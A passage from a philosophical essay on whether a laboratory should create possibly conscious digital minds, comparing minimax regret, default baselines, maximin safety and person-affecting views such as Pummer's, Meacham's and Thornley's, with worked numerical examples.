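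Engineers have a good reason to use a default as the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) presents a method for finding a strategy that is guaranteed to do at least as well as the one already in use, even when the model of the system is inaccurate. The method improves on the existing strategy where the model is accurate and keeps it elsewhere. A laboratory whose default is to abstain could do something similar. If it knew that one design would produce lives worth between +2 and +8, and another lives worth between −4 and +10, it would build the first and reject the second, which could turn out worse than abstaining.

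However, this guarantee is only as good as the default. If the default is to create the minds, the laboratory knows only that it will do no worse than creating them, which could mean a result of −40.

### Why people favour defaults

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, defends a preference for the status quo without using regret. His chooser has a set of probability distributions rather than one, and prefers an option only if its expected value is higher on all of them. A chooser who prefers neither option stays with the status quo, an assumption Bewley calls inertia. Suppose the laboratory knows only that the chance of flourishing is between 20% and 60%. The expected value of creating is then between −12 and +44, so the laboratory prefers neither option and carries on with what it was doing. Inertia also protects the chooser from a money pump, a series of trades that each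 look acceptable but together lead back to the starting point with less money.

Evidence can change this laboratory's decision more easily than it could under a strict default rule. Bewley's chooser creates the minds once the lowest credible chance of flourishing is above 2/7, even if suffering is still possible. But Bewley admits that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality"; it is an extra assumption that a rational person may make.

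Ordinary psychology may explain some of the appeal of defaults. Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, try to explain why people stick with the default more often when they have more options. They model people who expect to regret a bad choice among the ordinary options but not a decision to stick with the default. In one field study they cite, a small tasting booth in a grocery store generated more sales than a larger one. Another study suggests that doctors choosing between similar medicines may end up prescribing neither.

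In their model, the value of an ordinary option is its expected value minus K times its expected regret, where K measures how strongly the person feels regret. Regret compares the option with the best of the ordinary options, and the default has a fixed value. They give the example of a shopper who doesn't know whether she will like rose or hibiscus jam, and is equally likely to like either. The jam she likes will be worth 5 to her and the other 1, and K is 2. If the shop sells only one of the jams, it is worth 3 to her on average and she buys it. If the shop sells both, each jam has an expected regret of ½ × (5 − 1) = 2, so each is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and she buys nothing.

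The same thing could happen to a laboratory with two designs for digital minds. Suppose each design is worth +100 in one of two equally likely scenarios and −40 in the other, and the designs succeed in opposite scenarios. If only one design were available, its expected value would be 30, so the laboratory would build it. With both available, each has an expected regret of 70, and a laboratory with a K of 1 would value each design at −40 and build neither. Minimax regret differs from this calculation because it doesn't use probabilities and also counts the regret of keeping the default.

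Buturak and Evren exclude the default when they calculate the regret of the other options. They reason that someone who could imagine regretting leaving the default could presumably also imagine regretting staying with it. This reasoning is a problem for a moral rule that uses abstaining as its baseline, because such a rule counts the 40 that creating might lose relative to abstaining but not the 100 that abstaining might lose relative to creating.

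### Which default describes AI development?

Buturak and Evren define the default as what happens if the chooser doesn't actively select anything else. A laboratory that would have to set out to build ten digital minds abstains by default. The AI industry may create digital minds by default, because companies will keep training new systems unless something stops them, and some of those systems might turn out to be conscious.

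Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that someone will have created digital minds by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. When the experts were asked to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, their median estimate was that people would have intentionally created 37% of the digital minds in existence ten years later. One large group expected almost none of the minds to be created intentionally, another expected almost all, and a smaller group gave answers near half. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

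If digital minds are mostly by-products of AI development, the default is to continue development, which may create them, and preventing them takes a deliberate decision. If they are mostly created on purpose, the default is that nobody creates them until somebody decides to. A rule that assigns zero loss to the default therefore makes the moral choice depend on a forecast of developers' intentions, and experts are split on that forecast.

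Survey respondents also assessed a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, compared with no moratorium. Only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. One argument against it was that a temporary ban might become permanent, which would be a major loss if the existence of digital minds would be a great moral good. If creating is the default, that possibility would rule out a moratorium, however unlikely it was, but if abstaining is the default, it wouldn't count at all. Both results are too extreme to be good advice about a policy with expert arguments on both sides.

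Bewley's account of the status quo raises another difficulty. He says that rejecting a new alternative means carrying on with previous plans. A company may plan to train a larger system without planning to create a mind, even though the training might create one. Carrying on with the training is then the status quo, but the company hasn't decided to create digital minds.

### The worst available option

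Instead of asking how far an option falls below the best one, a chooser can ask how far it rises above the worst. Gulko and Leung call this difference safety:

safety of option f in scenario s = v(f, s) − (worst value on the menu in s)

Their rule, maximin safety, selects the option whose smallest safety is largest. Puppe and Schlag call the same rule maximin joy.

The idea makes sense in some competitions. Gulko and Leung imagine hunters running from a bear, each of whom only has to avoid being the slowest. The road may be wet or dry. On a wet road, sprinting covers 1 unit of distance, hustling covers 3, and jogging covers 2. On a dry road, sprinting covers 9, hustling covers 6, and jogging covers 2. A hunter who hustles is never the slowest as long as somebody else sprints and somebody jogs.

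For the laboratory, creating has a safety of 100 if the minds flourish and 0 if they suffer. Abstaining has a safety of 0 if they would flourish and 40 if they would suffer. The smallest safety of each option is 0, so they tie, and they would still tie if the good case were a million times better. Any two options tie in this way when neither is better in every scenario, because each is the worst available in at least one scenario.

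If the laboratory can create any share of the ten minds, maximin safety does give an answer. Creating a share x has a safety of 100x if the minds flourish and 40(1 − x) if they suffer. Maximin safety recommends the share that makes these equal, which is 2/7, while minimax regret recommends 5/7. In whole numbers, the laboratory would create three minds under maximin safety and seven under minimax regret.

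Adding a useless option can also break the tie. Suppose the laboratory could build the minds carelessly, for a value of +50 if they flourish and −60 if they suffer. Nobody would choose this over building them properly, but adding it gives proper creation a safety of at least 20 in both scenarios, so maximin safety now selects creating. If the added option were instead wasting money on an empty building, worth −5 either way, abstaining would have a safety of at least 5, and maximin safety would select abstaining.

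Gulko and Leung see this as an advantage in describing behaviour. In an experiment they recount, 36% of people chose a pen over $6, but 46% of another group chose it when the offer also included an uglier pen. Minimax regret can't produce this effect, because an option worse than another in every scenario never raises the best available value.

Maximin safety offers little moral guidance here because it judges a choice by how much better it is than the worst alternative. That comparison matters for a hunter who survives by being faster than somebody else, but a suffering mind is no better off just because the laboratory could have built it more carelessly.

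### An ideal that nobody can build

Some people may want to compare creating digital minds with an ideal of what those minds should be like. Suppose the ideal is ten minds whose design makes suffering impossible, and nobody yet knows how to build them. The ideal minds would be worth 100 in the scenario where minds of the ordinary design flourish, and i in the scenario where the ordinary ones suffer.

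Against this baseline, creating has losses of 0 and i + 40, and abstaining has losses of 100 and i. Creating has the larger maximum loss when i + 40 is above 100, so the choice changes to abstaining once i is above 60. For example, if i is 80, the largest loss is 120 for creating and 100 for abstaining. A laboratory that can vary the number of minds would create a share (100 − i)/140 of them. This share falls from 5/7 when i is 0 to 2/7 when i is 60 and 0 when i is 100.

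In the suffering scenario, the laboratory can't give the minds i units of happiness by creating them or by abstaining, so the ideal adds i to the loss from each option. Adding the same amount to both still changes the choice, because it makes the suffering scenario count for more, and creating does worse than abstaining there. If the ideal is equally good in both scenarios, as in the last row of the table, the baseline is a constant and the rule becomes maximin. Somebody who adopts minimax regret to avoid maximin's pessimism would therefore fail to avoid it by using such an ideal.

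### What could justify a baseline?

One argument for measuring from abstention is that doing harm is worse than failing to produce a benefit. A laboratory that creates miserable minds does harm, while one that abstains only fails to produce a benefit. This argument doesn't depend on what the industry would do by default, because a company that continues to build minds is still acting.

An abstention baseline goes much further than the argument justifies. It forbids any act that might do harm, whatever good it might do. It would even forbid having children, since any child might have a life that is bad overall. People who think causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit usually think it is worse by a limited amount. They can express this by giving suffering more weight while keeping the best available option as the baseline. The laboratory then abstains if the weight is above 2.5. A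 totalist who cares only about outcomes would not add this extra weight.

The justification for measuring from a default is that people are responsible for the changes they make to the course of events. That responsibility may matter when deciding whom to blame, but it is a poor guide to which outcome would be better. Suppose two laboratories have the same equipment and evidence. One planned last year to create ten minds, and the other made no plans. Measured from their defaults, the first should create the minds and the second should not, although the minds' prospects are the same in both places. A company could also protect a project from later criticism by starting it early.

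The best argument for using the best available option as the baseline is that a chooser can miss only what was attainable. Nobody can build the ideal minds, so a laboratory loses nothing by not creating them. (Whether an option still counts after it has lapsed is harder to say.) A critic can reply that the usual baseline isn't attainable either, because it is worth 100 if the minds flourish and 0 if they would suffer, and no single option delivers both. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how economists choose policies from data, describes regret as the loss from following the recommended policy instead of an "oracle" policy, which is chosen with knowledge of what a real chooser has to guess.

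A reasonable answer is that in each scenario the laboratory could have taken the action with the best result, even though it didn't know which action that was. No action available to it would have produced the ideal minds. Minimax regret is meant to measure how much worse the result is because the laboratory lacked knowledge, not because it lacked an option.

This answer has a weakness, because what is attainable depends partly on how hard the laboratory has tried. A laboratory that never looked for designs that can't suffer could call its risky design the best available. If it could search for such designs before building anything, it should include that search among its options.

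The popularity of this baseline among economists is little reason to use it. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations*, researchers usually take the way of measuring loss as given or choose it to obtain theoretical results. A totalist has a better reason to use the best available option as the baseline, because defaults depend on history and ideals include impossible designs, neither of which affects how much welfare the laboratory can produce.

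### The baseline and the zero point of welfare

The baseline affects the calculation differently from the zero point of welfare, the level above which a life counts as good, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose another company will create ten minds of the same kind whatever the laboratory does. This adds 100 to both of the laboratory's options if the minds flourish and subtracts 40 from both if they suffer. Creating is now worth +200 or −80, and abstaining +100 or −40. The regrets are still 40 for creating and 100 for abstaining, because both options shift by the same amount within each scenario. Puppe and Schlag include this feature among the axioms for minimax regret. Under their independence condition, adding a risk the chooser can't influence should not change how the options rank.

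Any baseline taken from the menu moves with the values in this way, but a fixed baseline doesn't. If the laboratory kept using 100 and 0 as its baseline after learning of the other company's plans, the largest loss would be 80 for creating and 40 for abstaining, so the laboratory would abstain because of minds it had no power over.

Moving the zero point of welfare changes the value of creating the ten minds but leaves abstaining at 0, because the minds exist only if the laboratory creates them. A critical level has the same effect. For people who exist either way, moving the zero point would change both options by the same amount, so it would cancel out in the comparison.

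If the zero point is 5 units lower than the laboratory thought, lives of +10 and −4 become +15 and +1. Creating is then worth 150 or 10, which is better than abstaining in both scenarios, so it is the choice under every baseline in the table. If the zero point is 11 units higher, the lives are worth −1 and −15, creating is worth −10 or −150, and abstaining is the choice under every baseline. The baseline can affect the choice only when neither option is better in every scenario, and that depends partly on the zero point.

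This could matter a great deal for digital minds whose lives are close to neutral. Some of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey suggested that, after training, such minds might work in predictable conditions and feel mildly good or nothing much at all. Suppose two people agree about everything that ten of these minds would feel, but one rates each life at +1 and the other rates it at −1. The first person would value creating all ten at +10 and the second at −10, and choosing a baseline would not settle which of them was right.

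## Person-affecting views and beings who might never exist

The regret of 100 for abstaining comes from ten happy lives that never begin, and many philosophers deny that a being who never exists can lose anything. Jan Narveson summed up their position in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Philosophers who accept the slogan agree that 100 is the wrong figure but disagree about what should replace it.

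### Who has a complaint?

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines two buttons. One creates Eve, who will have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and the other creates Zeke, who will have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button affects anyone else. If nobody presses Eve's button, she never exists, and Pummer holds that there can be no "ghostly" complaints from people who never exist. If somebody presses Zeke's button, Zeke exists and has good reason to complain. It is therefore wrong to create Zeke, but nobody has to create Eve. These two claims make up the procreation asymmetry.

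Pummer acknowledges that this explanation relies on a further asymmetry. Complaints can make an act wrong, but the absence of gratitude can't, even though Eve would have been grateful to exist. Many people find this asymmetry plausible, but a totalist will say that it merely restates the conclusion.

Some philosophers defend the asymmetry differently, by arguing that existing can't be better for Eve than never existing, because then never existing would have to be worse for someone who isn't there. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, points out that the same reasoning implies that existing can't be worse for Zeke either. A complaint-based view can avoid this problem, since Zeke's misery is bad for him whether or not his existence can be compared with never existing.

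Pummer's view is about which acts are permissible, and it leaves open which outcomes are better. One could think that creating ten happy minds would improve the world and still deny that anyone has a duty to create them. To apply minimax regret to such a view, we have to use the numbers in the table to represent the strength of the moral reasons for or against an option, instead of the value of its outcome.

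### Counting only those who exist either way

The simplest person-affecting view counts only individuals who will exist whatever the laboratory does. Thornley calls this view necessitarianism and calls everyone it leaves out "extra". The ten minds are extra, so on this view creating them is worth 0 whether they flourish or suffer.

Suppose the minds' work would also bring existing people a net benefit of k. Creating the minds is then worth k in both scenarios, and abstaining is worth 0. If k is above zero, creating is better in both scenarios, so the laboratory creates the minds. It would do so even if it knew that they would be miserable, and even if there were ten billion of them. If k is slightly below zero, the laboratory abstains, however wonderful the minds' lives would have been.

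Thornley gives a case that leads many people to reject person-affecting views. In it, Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If extra people don't matter, she acted wrongly, but it seems clear that she acted rightly. Digital minds could make such choices common, because a company might find miserable systems just as useful as happy ones.

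### Counting misery but not happiness

The procreation asymmetry avoids this result by counting only the bad lives. Creating the ten minds is then worth 0 if they flourish and −40 if they suffer. Abstaining is worth 0 in both scenarios, so it is as good as creating if the minds would flourish and better if they would suffer. The laboratory therefore doesn't need minimax regret, or any other special rule, to choose to abstain.

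The rule matters again if existing people benefit from the minds' creation. If these people gain k in both scenarios, creating the minds is worth k when the minds flourish and k − 40 when they suffer. When k is between 0 and 40, abstaining has a regret of k in the flourishing scenario, and creating has a regret of 40 − k in the suffering scenario. The laboratory therefore creates the minds when k is greater than 40 − k, or when k is above 20.

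| View | Creating, if the minds flourish | Creating, if they suffer | Largest regret of creating | Largest regret of abstaining | Creates if k is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 100 + k | k − 40 | 40 − k | 100 + k | any value from 0 to 40 |
| Only those who exist either way count | k | k | 0 | k | above 0 |
| Procreation asymmetry | k | k − 40 | 40 − k | k | above 20 |

A maximin chooser who accepted the asymmetry would create the minds only if k were above 40, enough to offset the suffering fully. Minimax regret requires half as much, because it also counts the benefit that existing people would miss if the minds turned out to be happy.

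If the laboratory can create some of the minds, and the benefit to existing people is proportional to their number, the share that minimizes the largest regret is k/40. When k is 10, that share is a quarter of the population, which in whole numbers means creating two of the ten minds. The laboratory would create none if it had to choose between all and none. A chooser who gives no weight to the minds' happiness will therefore risk making some of them miserable for a fairly small benefit to humans.

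All ten minds in this example have the same fate, but in a larger population some would probably be happy and others miserable. If nine flourish and one suffers, a totalist would value the outcome at 90 − 4 = 86, while someone who counts only the misery would value it at −4. Thornley calls a view "very hard" if extra good lives can never make up for extra bad ones. On his "hard" views, they can make up for extra bad lives but not for harm to people who would exist anyway, and on his "soft" views they can make up for both. With trillions of digital minds, at least one bad life is close to certain, so a very hard view would rule out almost any large population of them unless existing people gained a lot.

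Pummer rejects the very hard position and thinks it permissible to create billions of very happy people along with one person whose life is barely miserable. But Pummer thinks it would be wrong to create someone with 60 years of suffering for the sake of any number of marginally happy people.

### Can possible happiness justify a risk?

Entering 0 for the flourishing minds treats their happiness as irrelevant. Pummer argues that happiness can make creation permissible without making it a duty. In one example, pressing a button creates a person who has a 99% chance of 60 years of happiness with no suffering and a 1% chance of six months of suffering with no happiness. Pummer thinks pressing the button is permissible, and rejects the argument that nobody should press it because they would probably be doing something optional and might be doing something wrong. The asymmetry's table similarly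 implies that nobody should create the ten minds.

Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which can make it wrong not to do something, from permitting reasons, which can only make an act permissible. Someone who could save a stranger by sacrificing both legs has a requiring reason to save the stranger and a permitting reason to refuse. In the button case, the small risk of suffering is a weak requiring reason against pressing, and the large chance of happiness is a strong permitting reason for pressing.

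A single number can't represent both kinds of reason. Suppose a unit of expected happiness can justify a unit of expected suffering. If p is the probability that the ten minds would flourish, creating them is permissible when 100p is at least 40(1 − p), which means p is at least 2/7. A totalist who maximizes expected value has the same threshold but must create the minds if p is above it. On Pummer's view, the laboratory may still decline to create them, even if the minds are certain to flourish.

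Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, offers a more general theory, using principles that reduce choices under uncertainty to choices without it, and choices involving many people to choices involving one. According to Pummer, the reasons in Thomas's theory depend on a person's expected overall welfare, while Pummer counts happiness and suffering separately. If one of the ten minds has a 60% chance of flourishing, its expected welfare is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4. Its prospects are good, but there is no requirement to create it. If its chance of flourishing is only 20%, its expected welfare is −1.2, and there is a reason not to create it.

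Thomas develops several versions of the theory. In the hard versions, creating good lives can't justify harming people who exist independently of the choice. A hard version would rule out creating the ten minds if doing so left existing people even slightly worse off overall.

These solutions use probabilities, which followers of minimax regret were trying to avoid. One could instead apply minimax regret to each mind separately. Suppose a guardian must choose, on behalf of one mind, between no life and a life worth either +10 or −4. The largest possible regret is 4 from choosing the life and 10 from choosing no life, so the guardian chooses the life. The laboratory could then treat creating the mind as permissible but not required. But the guardian counts the missed 10 as a loss to a mind that never lives, and defenders of the asymmetry deny that it is one.

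### Regret added up person by person

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, develops a view that resembles minimax regret but measures each individual's shortfall separately. An individual's peak is the highest welfare that the individual has under any available option, counting nonexistence as 0. The harm done by an option is then

harm of option f = sum, over everyone who exists under f, of (peak − welfare under f)

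The Harm Minimizing View permits an option if no other option does less harm. Suppose Ann and Ben could have 10 each, or Ann could have 15 and Ben 0. Ann's peak is 15 and Ben's is 10. The equal option does 5 units of harm, all to Ann, and the unequal option does 10, all to Ben, so the view permits only the equal option.

When the same people exist under every option, the sum of their peak welfare levels is fixed, so minimizing harm is equivalent to maximizing total welfare. Meacham and a totalist disagree only when the choice affects who exists, because an individual who doesn't exist under an option can't be harmed by it.

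Creating the ten minds does no harm if they flourish. If they suffer, each mind's welfare is 4 below its peak of 0, so the total harm is 40. Abstaining harms nobody in either scenario. The procreation asymmetry gives the same results.

Meacham sets uncertainty aside, so anyone applying his view to uncertain choices has to decide how to combine it with a decision rule. The method matters once existing people gain k from creation. Abstaining then leaves them k below their peak in both scenarios, while creating does 0 or 40 units of harm. A laboratory that minimizes the largest harm creates only if k is above 40. If it instead minimizes the largest regret, defined as an option's harm minus the least harm possible in that scenario, the threshold falls to 20. The first method is more cautious because, like maximin, it uses a constant baseline.

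In his reply to a critic, Meacham also mentions that probabilities can be included by assessing harm using a person's expected welfare. Creating any of the ten minds then does no harm if its chance of flourishing is above 2/7, because its expected welfare is above 0.

### Pairing up different individuals

The Harm Minimizing View needs a further part to address what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child, whose life will be hard but worth living. If she waited until she was 21, she could give a child a much better start. It seems wrong not to wait, and the natural explanation is that waiting would be better for her child. But the child she would have later would be a different person, so having a child now doesn't make anyone worse off.

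Meacham's solution is to pair individuals across outcomes even if they are not the same person. He calls the paired individuals counterparts. For each ordered pair of outcomes, a saturating counterpart relation meets four conditions:

1. No individual has more than one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two individuals share one.
2. Individuals who exist before the choice are paired with individuals who have exactly the same history up to that point.
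3. As many individuals as possible have counterparts.
4. Among the pairings that meet the first three conditions, the relation uses one that gives the option the least harm.

The girl's two possible children are therefore counterparts. If the earlier child has a welfare of 5 and the later one would have 10, having the earlier child does 5 units of harm and waiting does none. The same reasoning applies to designs for digital minds. Suppose the laboratory could build ten minds with lives worth +5, ten different minds with lives worth +10, or none. Building the first group would do 50 units of harm, so the laboratory may build the second group or nobody.

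This gives the intuitive answer, but a mind with a life worth +5 gains nothing when a stranger with a different design gets a life worth +10 instead. Meacham anticipates the complaint that such pairings may make a view only "person-affecting-ish". He replies that a view is interesting if it solves Parfit's problems, whatever people call it.

### When two happy populations rule each other out

The Harm Minimizing View can also forbid creating happy minds because the laboratory has more than one way to do it. Suppose the laboratory can create three minds with welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, three minds with 2 each, or nobody. Creating the unequal group does 1 unit of harm, because the mind at 1 has a counterpart at 2. Creating the equal group also does 1 unit of harm, because one of its minds has a counterpart at 3. Creating nobody does no harm, so on this view the laboratory must create nobody.

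The laboratory could permissibly create either the equal group or the unequal group if the only alternative were creating nobody. Each becomes impermissible because the other is available. Nobody in either group has a bad life, and each group has a total welfare of 6.

Meacham discusses a similar case, in which the options are to create nobody, two people with well-being of 5 and 10, or two others with 6 and 9. He accepts that only creating nobody is permissible. He suggests that people who find this odd are assuming that an option that is permissible in one choice stays permissible when another option is added. He argues that this assumption is false. If the second pair would instead have 10 and 20, it would seem wrong to create the first pair, even though doing so would be permissible if the only alternative were to create nobody.

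He also argues that rejecting the assumption solves a paradox of Parfit's. Consider three populations:

- A has ten people at 10.
- B has ten people at 10 and ten more at 5.
- C has twenty people at 9.

When only A and B are available, either choice seems permissible. C seems better than B, and A seems better than C. These judgments can't all be right if adding an option never affects the comparison between the others. On Meacham's view, they can all be right. When all three options are available, the harms are 0 for A, 40 for B and 10 for C, so only A is permissible.

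Ordinary morality provides some support. In one of Pummer's cases, somebody can make a great personal sacrifice to save two strangers, Albert and Betty, make the same sacrifice to save only Albert, or do nothing. Doing nothing is permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only Albert is wrong, although it would be permissible if Betty could not be saved.

These examples show that an added option can make a difference, but they don't justify the result about the three minds. In Pummer's case, saving both strangers is better for Betty and worse for nobody. In Meacham's case of 10 and 20, both people do better than their counterparts. But changing welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 2 and 2 makes one mind better off and another worse off. It is hard to see why being able to divide the same total in two ways should be a reason to create nobody.

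Thornley describes a common version of this problem in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. Parents of twins can give either child slightly more attention. Whatever they do, at least one twin could have done better, so a view that counts only such harms seems to make it wrong to have twins. Meacham's pairing avoids the problem if the parents can only give one twin a welfare of 99 and the other 100, because it pairs the child at 99 in one option with the child at 99 in the other, and likewise for the children at 100. But if the parents can also divide their attention equally and give both twins 99.5, each way of having twins does half a unit of harm, and the view implies that they must have neither. A laboratory that divides computing power among digital minds would have many options like these, so the view would often forbid it to create more than one.

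Permitting reasons, which the Harm Minimizing View does not include, could prevent this. If happiness can justify creating a mind, as Pummer thinks, 6 units of happiness might justify 1 unit of harm.

### Thornley's non-identity dilemma

Thornley also argues that no person-affecting view can be right. He rejects the claim that, other things being equal, people may create someone with a good life but don't have to. Suppose the only options are to create Amy, whose life would be barely good at +1, or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful at +100. Narrow person-affecting views permit creating either, while wide views, such as Meacham's, require creating Bobby.

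Against narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both Amy and Bobby with mediocre lives at +10. A narrow view now has to accept at least one of these conclusions:

- Creating Amy alone at +1 is permissible, although creating both would be better for Amy, give Bobby a good life and leave them equally well off.
- Creating both is permissible, although it lowers Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to add a mediocre life. Even totalism forbids this, because the total falls from 100 to 20.
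- Only creating Bobby alone is permissible. An option that is itself wrong has then made it wrong to create Amy alone.

Thornley compares the third conclusion to an old joke in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

A defender of narrow views can reply that the added option gives Amy a complaint, since she could have had 10 instead of 1. Thornley answers that this complaint backfires, because creating Bobby instead is no better for Amy, who then doesn't exist. Pummer's rescue case doesn't fully answer this objection, because the option that makes it wrong to save only Albert is permissible. The third conclusion still seems the least bad of the three, and defenders who already let added options affect permissibility may be willing to accept it.

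The argument against wide views uses two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy at +1. Pulling the right lever prevents the creation of Bobby, who would otherwise exist at +100. Taken separately, each choice is optional, because nobody has to create a happy person. Suppose someone ties the levers together, so that the only options are to pull both or neither. Pulling both creates Amy instead of Bobby, which is wrong on wide views. If pulling both is permissible when the levers are separate, whether it is wrong depends on whether the levers are tied together. If it is wrong either way, whether someone may decline to create Bobby depends on whether they created Amy earlier, perhaps decades ago.

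A company that releases one system after another would face choices like this. If it had created a barely happy digital mind last year, a wide view of the second kind would require it to create a much happier one this year if it could. The view would also forbid it to create a moderately happy mind now if it had passed up the chance to create a very happy one.

Thornley considers Olle Risberg's reply that tying the levers together matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley responds with a case that has four buttons, one for each combination. Risberg's reply would permit creating only Amy even though the button for creating only Bobby is right next to it, which goes against the spirit of wide views. Another reply is that a person should choose a permissible plan and stick to it, so earlier choices can matter. Thornley asks whose interests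 this would protect, since Amy already exists and, on a person-affecting view, Bobby loses nothing by not existing.

That question is hard to answer on a wide view. Narrow views avoid the problem with the levers, and Thornley notes that a growing number of philosophers accept that one may create Amy instead of Bobby. The dilemma therefore makes person-affecting views harder to accept, but it doesn't refute them.

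Thornley concludes that people are required to create good lives when all else is equal. If he is right, the entry for the flourishing minds should be above 0, but under minimax regret the laboratory should create the ten minds only if that entry is above 40. Someone convinced by the dilemma could therefore give the happiness of possible beings less than 40% of the weight that totalists give it, and still abstain.

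### Copying a mind that already exists

Thornley's other argument concerns people who divide. If surgeons leave Anna alone, her life will be worth 80. If they divide her brain and put each half into a replica of her body, her life before the operation will be worth 70, and the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, will then have lives worth 100 each. Both will have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness will continue into both.

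If Lefty and Righty count as extra, hard views forbid the operation, because Anna gets 70 with it and 80 without it. But the operation seems good for Anna. If only Lefty survived, Anna would have 70 followed by 100, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make that worse for her. Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight each doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Anna would have 10 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty would have 60 each afterwards. The total is then 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 Anna would have without the operation. The operation still looks worse, although Thornley argues that it would be better for Anna.

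If Lefty and Righty don't count as extra people, their welfare counts in full, and the problems of totalism return. A person-affecting view that adds up welfare could then require people with wonderful lives to divide into a vast number of successors whose lives are barely worth living.

Thornley writes about divided brains, and something similar could become routine with software if digital minds are possible. Suppose a laboratory runs one digital mind, whose future is worth +10 if it flourishes or −4 if it suffers. The laboratory could pause the program, duplicate it, and resume ten copies from the same state, which would either all flourish or all suffer, with each future worth the same as the original's. If all ten count as continuations of the original, copying is worth +100 or −40 and not copying is worth +10 or −4. The largest regret is 36 for copying and 90 for not copying, so minimax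 regret selects copying. If one copy counts as the original and the other nine count as extra, the asymmetry counts the nine copies' misery but not their happiness. Copying is then worth +10 or −40, so minimax regret selects not copying.

The first way of counting makes the creation of the first mind extremely important. A laboratory that accepts the asymmetry would refuse to start ten minds from a program that has never run, because nobody exists yet who could benefit. But if somebody had already run the program for an hour, the laboratory would have to count the happiness of every copy, even if the ten minds had the same futures in both cases.

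Whether copying is a case of fission depends on what matters in survival. In Thornley's example, the stream of consciousness continues without a break, and each half of the brain is physically part of the original. A paused program has a gap in its experience, and a copy may run on different hardware. Someone who thinks that physical continuity matters can say that the nine copies are new beings with the original's memories. If memory, character and functional organisation are enough, pausing and duplicating a mind raises the same problem as Thornley's example.

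Defenders of person-affecting views can instead blame adding up welfare, or the assumption that people must always do what is best. Thornley replies that totalists could give up both too, so person-affecting views gain no advantage. Defenders can also say that dividing is less troubling than creating strangers, because it benefits the person who divides. Thornley thinks this doesn't help much if creating one more happy copy of somebody takes priority over relieving another person's suffering. This worry is serious for digital minds, because a company could produce enormous numbers of such copies while humans or other digital minds went without help.

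### After the minds exist

Once the laboratory has created the ten minds, they are no longer merely possible. If the minds are happy, they may be glad that the laboratory didn't abstain. It might seem that their happiness now counts in full, and that abstaining would have been a loss of 100 after all.

Actualism, a view that counts everyone who exists in the actual world at any time, makes this thought precise, but a strong form of it gives little guidance to someone still deciding, because its verdict depends on what they choose. Suppose the minds would flourish, with a welfare of 100, and creating them would leave existing people worse off by 30. If the laboratory creates them, their welfare counts, and creating them is better by 70. If it abstains, they never exist, so their welfare doesn't count, and creating them would have been worse by 30. Whichever choice the laboratory makes is therefore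 right. If the minds would instead suffer, with a welfare of −40, and existing people would gain 10, whichever choice it makes is wrong. If it creates the minds, their suffering counts and the total is −30, so it should have abstained. If it abstains, their suffering doesn't count, so it should have created them for the sake of the 10 that existing people would have gained.

Defenders of the asymmetry can avoid this by judging each option from the standpoint of those who would exist if the laboratory took it. Minds who are created can complain if they suffer, so the regret of creating them is 0 if they flourish and 40 if they suffer. Abstaining leaves no minds to complain, so its regret is 0 in both scenarios. The gratitude of minds who do exist doesn't change this, because it doesn't give minds who were never created a complaint.

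The existence of the ten minds does affect what the laboratory may do next. Suppose it still can't tell whether they are flourishing, and the rest of each life is worth +10 if they are and −4 if they aren't. The laboratory can keep them running or switch them off painlessly. The minds exist either way, so a person-affecting view can count everything they stand to gain or lose. If switching off a flourishing mind deprives it of the remaining +10, the largest possible regret is 100 for switching off all ten and 40 for keeping them running.

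These are the figures from the totalist's original table. A laboratory that accepts the asymmetry and follows minimax regret would therefore refuse to create the minds, but if it created them by accident, it would keep them running, even with no better evidence that they were happy.

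## Menu dependence: how an unchosen option changes the choice

A laboratory that follows minimax regret creates the ten minds if the only alternative is to create none. If engineers then offer it a second design, it may build nothing, even though it would build either design if the other were not available. Decision theorists call this menu dependence. It happens because regret compares every option with the best one available, and a new option can raise that standard even if nobody chooses it.

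### A rival architecture

Suppose nobody knows which of two internal signals would feel good to a digital mind. The first design keeps one signal high and the rival design keeps the other high, so one design would flourish and the other would suffer. Ten minds of the first design are still worth +100 if they flourish and −40 if they suffer. Ten minds of the rival design are worth +120 if they flourish and −30 if they suffer.

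| Option | Value if the first design would flourish | Value if it would suffer | Regret if it would flourish | Regret if it would suffer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| First design | 100 | −40 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Rival design | −30 | 120 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

Abstaining has the smallest maximum regret, shown in the last column, so the laboratory abstains. But if it had to choose between abstaining and just one of the designs, it would create the design. With only the first design available, the maximum regret is 100 for abstaining and 40 for creating. With only the rival available, it is 120 for abstaining and 30 for creating.

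The rival raises the best value in the suffering scenario from 0 to 120, which adds 120 to the regret of both older options in that scenario. The first design already had a regret of 40 there, so its largest regret rises to 160. Abstaining had no regret there, so its largest regret rises only to 120.

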